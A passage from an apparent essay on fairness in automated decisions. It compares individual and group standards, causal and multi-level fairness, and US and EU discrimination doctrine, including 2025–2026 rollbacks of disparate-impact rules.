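Another argument is that policy acts on populations. A legislator writing an admissions rule doesn't know who will apply, so she has to compare rules by their effects on large numbers of people. That supports using group-level measures to choose a rule. But if she knows a rule will reject half the applicants because of their sex, she knows it will wrong individuals, even if she can't name them.

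Sometimes nobody can name the victims of discrimination, even afterwards. The director of Feryn, a Belgian firm, said publicly that he would not hire immigrants to fit doors because customers didn't want them in their homes. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was direct discrimination even without an identifiable complainant, since such statements would deter people from applying. An individualist can still accept the ruling, because Feryn's victims presumably existed.

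### Whether the two standards really conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict mostly comes from unstated assumptions about why groups differ. By "individual fairness" he means Dwork's rule that similar people should get similar treatment. Once a college has decided why one group has lower test scores, it can find a suitable standard of either kind:

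| Why scores differ | Individual standard | Group standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust social structures | Compare people after adjusting scores for group | Demographic parity |
| Personal choices | Compare people by their raw scores | Equal calibration (predictions match actual success rates equally well in each group) |

Suppose disadvantage lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points. A college can then treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. If it admits the applicant with 1,500 and rejects someone from the other group with 1,550, the rejected applicant can't complain of losing to someone less qualified unless he disputes the college's explanation of the gap.

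Binns also questions whether Dwork's rule is about individuals at all. Some philosophers and lawyers think that each person deserves to be assessed on their own case, without generalising from people who resemble them. A formula can't do this, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. The point also applies to counterfactual fairness, which concerns the average person with a given profile whenever the profile doesn't determine everything relevant.

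I think Binns is right about Dwork's rule, but his argument does not remove the conflict between causal standards. The 100 points are an average. If disadvantage lowered half the group's scores by 200 points and did not affect the other half's, adding 100 to everyone's score would leave every member 100 points away from the score they would have had without the disadvantage.

In the example of the college with 400 places, someone who considers every effect of group membership unfair must also choose between the group and individual levels. Requiring no average effect permits the group-specific rates, while counterfactual fairness permits only the lottery, which produces 80 fewer graduates. The gap in scores has the same explanation in both cases, so the disagreement is about whether fairness is owed to individuals or to groups.

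### Luck and choice

Binns traces the judgement about why groups differ to luck egalitarianism. This family of views holds that inequality is unjust if it results from brute luck, but not if it results from free choices whose consequences people could reasonably foresee.

Loftus and colleagues defend causal standards by arguing that decisions should depend as little as possible on factors outside a person's control, such as their perceived race or birthplace. They also cite surveys in which most people favoured redistribution and considered how much control others had over their situation.

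Nobody chooses their race or sex. If everything that follows from an unchosen attribute is a matter of luck, then all of its effects are unjust, whichever causal path they take. This argument supports counterfactual fairness over standards that exempt some paths. But it also implies that the effects of having particular parents or a particular first language are unjust, because people don't choose those either. Egalitarians disagree about whether the same is true of natural talent.

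The usual objection is that some paths run through choices people endorse. In the simplified Berkeley model, a fifth of women apply to arts and humanities but would have applied to science as men. Suppose one of them loves literature and is glad she does. It seems insulting to call her taste bad luck and compensate her for it. Ronald Dworkin, whose work inspired much of luck egalitarianism, thought that people are generally responsible for tastes they identify with.

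Loftus and colleagues would reply that applicants had some say in which department they chose, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of role models. That is true, and it makes the path through department choice hard to classify. Some of these women may be glad of their choice, and others may feel pushed into it, but a path-specific standard has to classify the path as fair or unfair for all of them. Recording who endorses their choice would not fully solve this, since the same social pressure may have produced the endorsement.

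Critics also object that luck egalitarianism can excuse too much inequality. Binns gives the example of someone who gives up a better-paid career to help others. The choice is free and informed, but it doesn't follow that the person should end up much worse off. If women make this choice more often than men, treating the causal path from gender through career choice to pay as fair would excuse part of the pay gap.

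### When the neighbourhood is the cause

People don't choose where they grow up, and the conditions there affect everyone who lives there. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, treat these conditions as a protected attribute in their own right. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person been advantaged both as an individual and in their surroundings. As evidence that surroundings matter, they cite a study in which patients hospitalised with sepsis were more likely to be readmitted if they came from poorer neighbourhoods, even when their individual risk factors were the same.

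In their main example, a neighbourhood's socioeconomic status affects the racial discrimination its residents perceive, and both affect residents' other characteristics, such as body weight. These in turn affect an outcome such as smoking. Let N be 1 for a disadvantaged neighbourhood and A be 1 for a person who perceives discrimination. A simple version with made-up numbers is:

M = A + 2N + U_M

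Ŷ = 3M

Being disadvantaged in both ways raises the prediction by 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 points. A designer who corrects only for A removes 3 of those points and leaves 6.

Mhasawade and Chunara simulated ten datasets of 2,000 people each. Predictions stopped changing with the protected attributes only when they corrected for both levels and for the effect of one on the other. Accuracy fell only slightly. The data came from their own causal graph, so the simulation shows how unfairness can remain, but not how much of it remains in real predictions. (The printed formula also subtracts the same amount from everyone's prediction, which would leave every difference unchanged. To work, the correction has to depend on each person's own disadvantage.)

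The method assumes that nothing hidden confounds the two levels and that residents' characteristics do not affect the neighbourhood variable. The second condition excludes average income, because residents' incomes determine it. This is a problem for the main example, since researchers usually measure a neighbourhood's socioeconomic status from its residents' incomes, education and jobs. The problem may be small in a large neighbourhood, because one resident hardly changes the average.

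Multi-level fairness separates the question of what causes an unfair decision from the question of who is owed fairness. The cause can be a property of a whole neighbourhood even though the person with the complaint is an individual. One can therefore accept much of what Young says about social structures and still think that institutions owe fairness to individuals. But the counterfactual needs to specify the intervention, because moving one family to a richer area could have different effects from improving the area for everyone.

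### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law addresses individuals through the doctrine of disparate treatment and groups through the doctrine of disparate impact.

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. The Supreme Court ruled against it, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. A case under Title VII now has three steps:

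1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact concern different causes. In a disparate-treatment case, a court asks whether the employer would have treated the person differently had their race or sex been different. In a disparate-impact case, it asks how much an employer's practice adds to the gap between groups. A court can therefore find disparate impact without knowing what anyone would have been like had their race been different. The effect of a practice is close to what Holland wanted statisticians to study.

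Suppose the college with 400 places were an employer that selected by score alone, and so accepted 48% of group 0 and 32% of group 1. Federal guidelines adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is two thirds, so the employer would have to defend its test.

The two doctrines can conflict in practice. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out everyone's results on a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was disparate treatment. But if any one of the successful white candidates had been Black, the department would probably still have thrown out the results, so that candidate's own race had little or no effect on what happened to them. The department was reacting to the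 racial make-up of the whole list, so even this finding of disparate treatment seems to rest on a counterfactual about a group.

### The law in Europe and America in late 2026

EU legislation forbids both direct and indirect discrimination. Under the racial equality directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin than someone else "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that would put people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Other directives define sex discrimination similarly.

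The Court of Justice has also allowed claims from people outside the disadvantaged group. In a 2015 Bulgarian case, an electricity company had installed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, out of customers' reach, but below two metres in other districts. The complainant ran a shop in the Roma district but was not Roma. The Court held that the directive protected her too. Changing only her ethnicity would not have brought her meter within reach, so a test based on that change would have found no discrimination. The relevant cause was the district's ethnic make-up, much as in multi-level fairness.

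In the United States, federal agencies are removing disparate impact from their rules. An April 2025 executive order directed them to eliminate it from regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer advocacy group. The Justice Department dropped it from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

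In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its lending rules, and it now reads the credit discrimination statute as not covering disparate impact (summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Two organisations sued over it on October 29, according to the centre that represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In housing, HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its own disparate-impact regulations and leave questions of disparate impact to the courts.

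The fullest legal argument for these changes is a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argues that if employers are liable for unequal results alone, they will make decisions by race to protect themselves, as New Haven did. It treats disparate impact as only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It also treats aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and holds that only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability.

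This would largely turn the group-level doctrine into a method of proving the individual-level one. It is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost despite the finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case. Its opinion is the executive's position, not a court ruling, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. The employment commission's guidelines may not last much longer, however, since Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

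The Supreme Court has already made a similar change to voting law in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which limits liability under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the evidence strongly suggests that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Under the ruling, minority voters are entitled to the same chance of electing their preferred candidate that a randomly selected voter would have under the state's permissible criteria for drawing districts. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* objects that Congress amended the section in 1982 to cover unequal results as well as intent. A minority group may now have no claim if a state splits up its neighbourhoods for partisan reasons, even if the group loses its chance of electing its preferred candidate.

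### Using statistics to prove one person's claim

Even a court concerned only with intent may have to rely on statistics, because employers rarely admit to discrimination. But a pattern across a group doesn't show which of its members the employer harmed.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men submit equally good applications to a firm, which hires 40 of the women and 50 of the men. If we ignore chance and assume that the two groups differ in nothing else that matters, the earlier bounds for rates of 0.5 and 0.4 imply that between 10 and 50 women were rejected because of their sex. For each of the 60 rejected women, the probability that she is one of them is therefore between 17% and 83%. If each has to prove that she was probably rejected because of her sex, these figures alone won't be enough, and all 60 could lose their cases even though at least 10 of them were rejected for that reason.

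In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court dealt with this problem by shifting the burden of proof. A trucking company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, 8 of them Black. The government used figures like these and testimony about particular cases to prove a pattern of discrimination. The Court then presumed that the company had discriminated against each minority applicant it rejected, unless the company could show a lawful reason. EU law also shifts the burden once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

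The Court was less willing to rely on statistics in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A study of murder cases in Georgia had found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black, after adjusting for other features of the cases. The Court assumed that the study was valid, but upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence because he had not proved that anyone acted with a discriminatory purpose in his own case.

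When it is clearer how many jobs were lost than who lost them, some American courts divide the back pay among everyone who might have been hired. If the firm in the example had to pay for ten jobs, each of the 60 rejected women would get a sixth of one job's back pay. The firm would pay for the smallest harm consistent with the figures, but a woman who lost a job because of her sex would receive no more than one who would have been rejected anyway.
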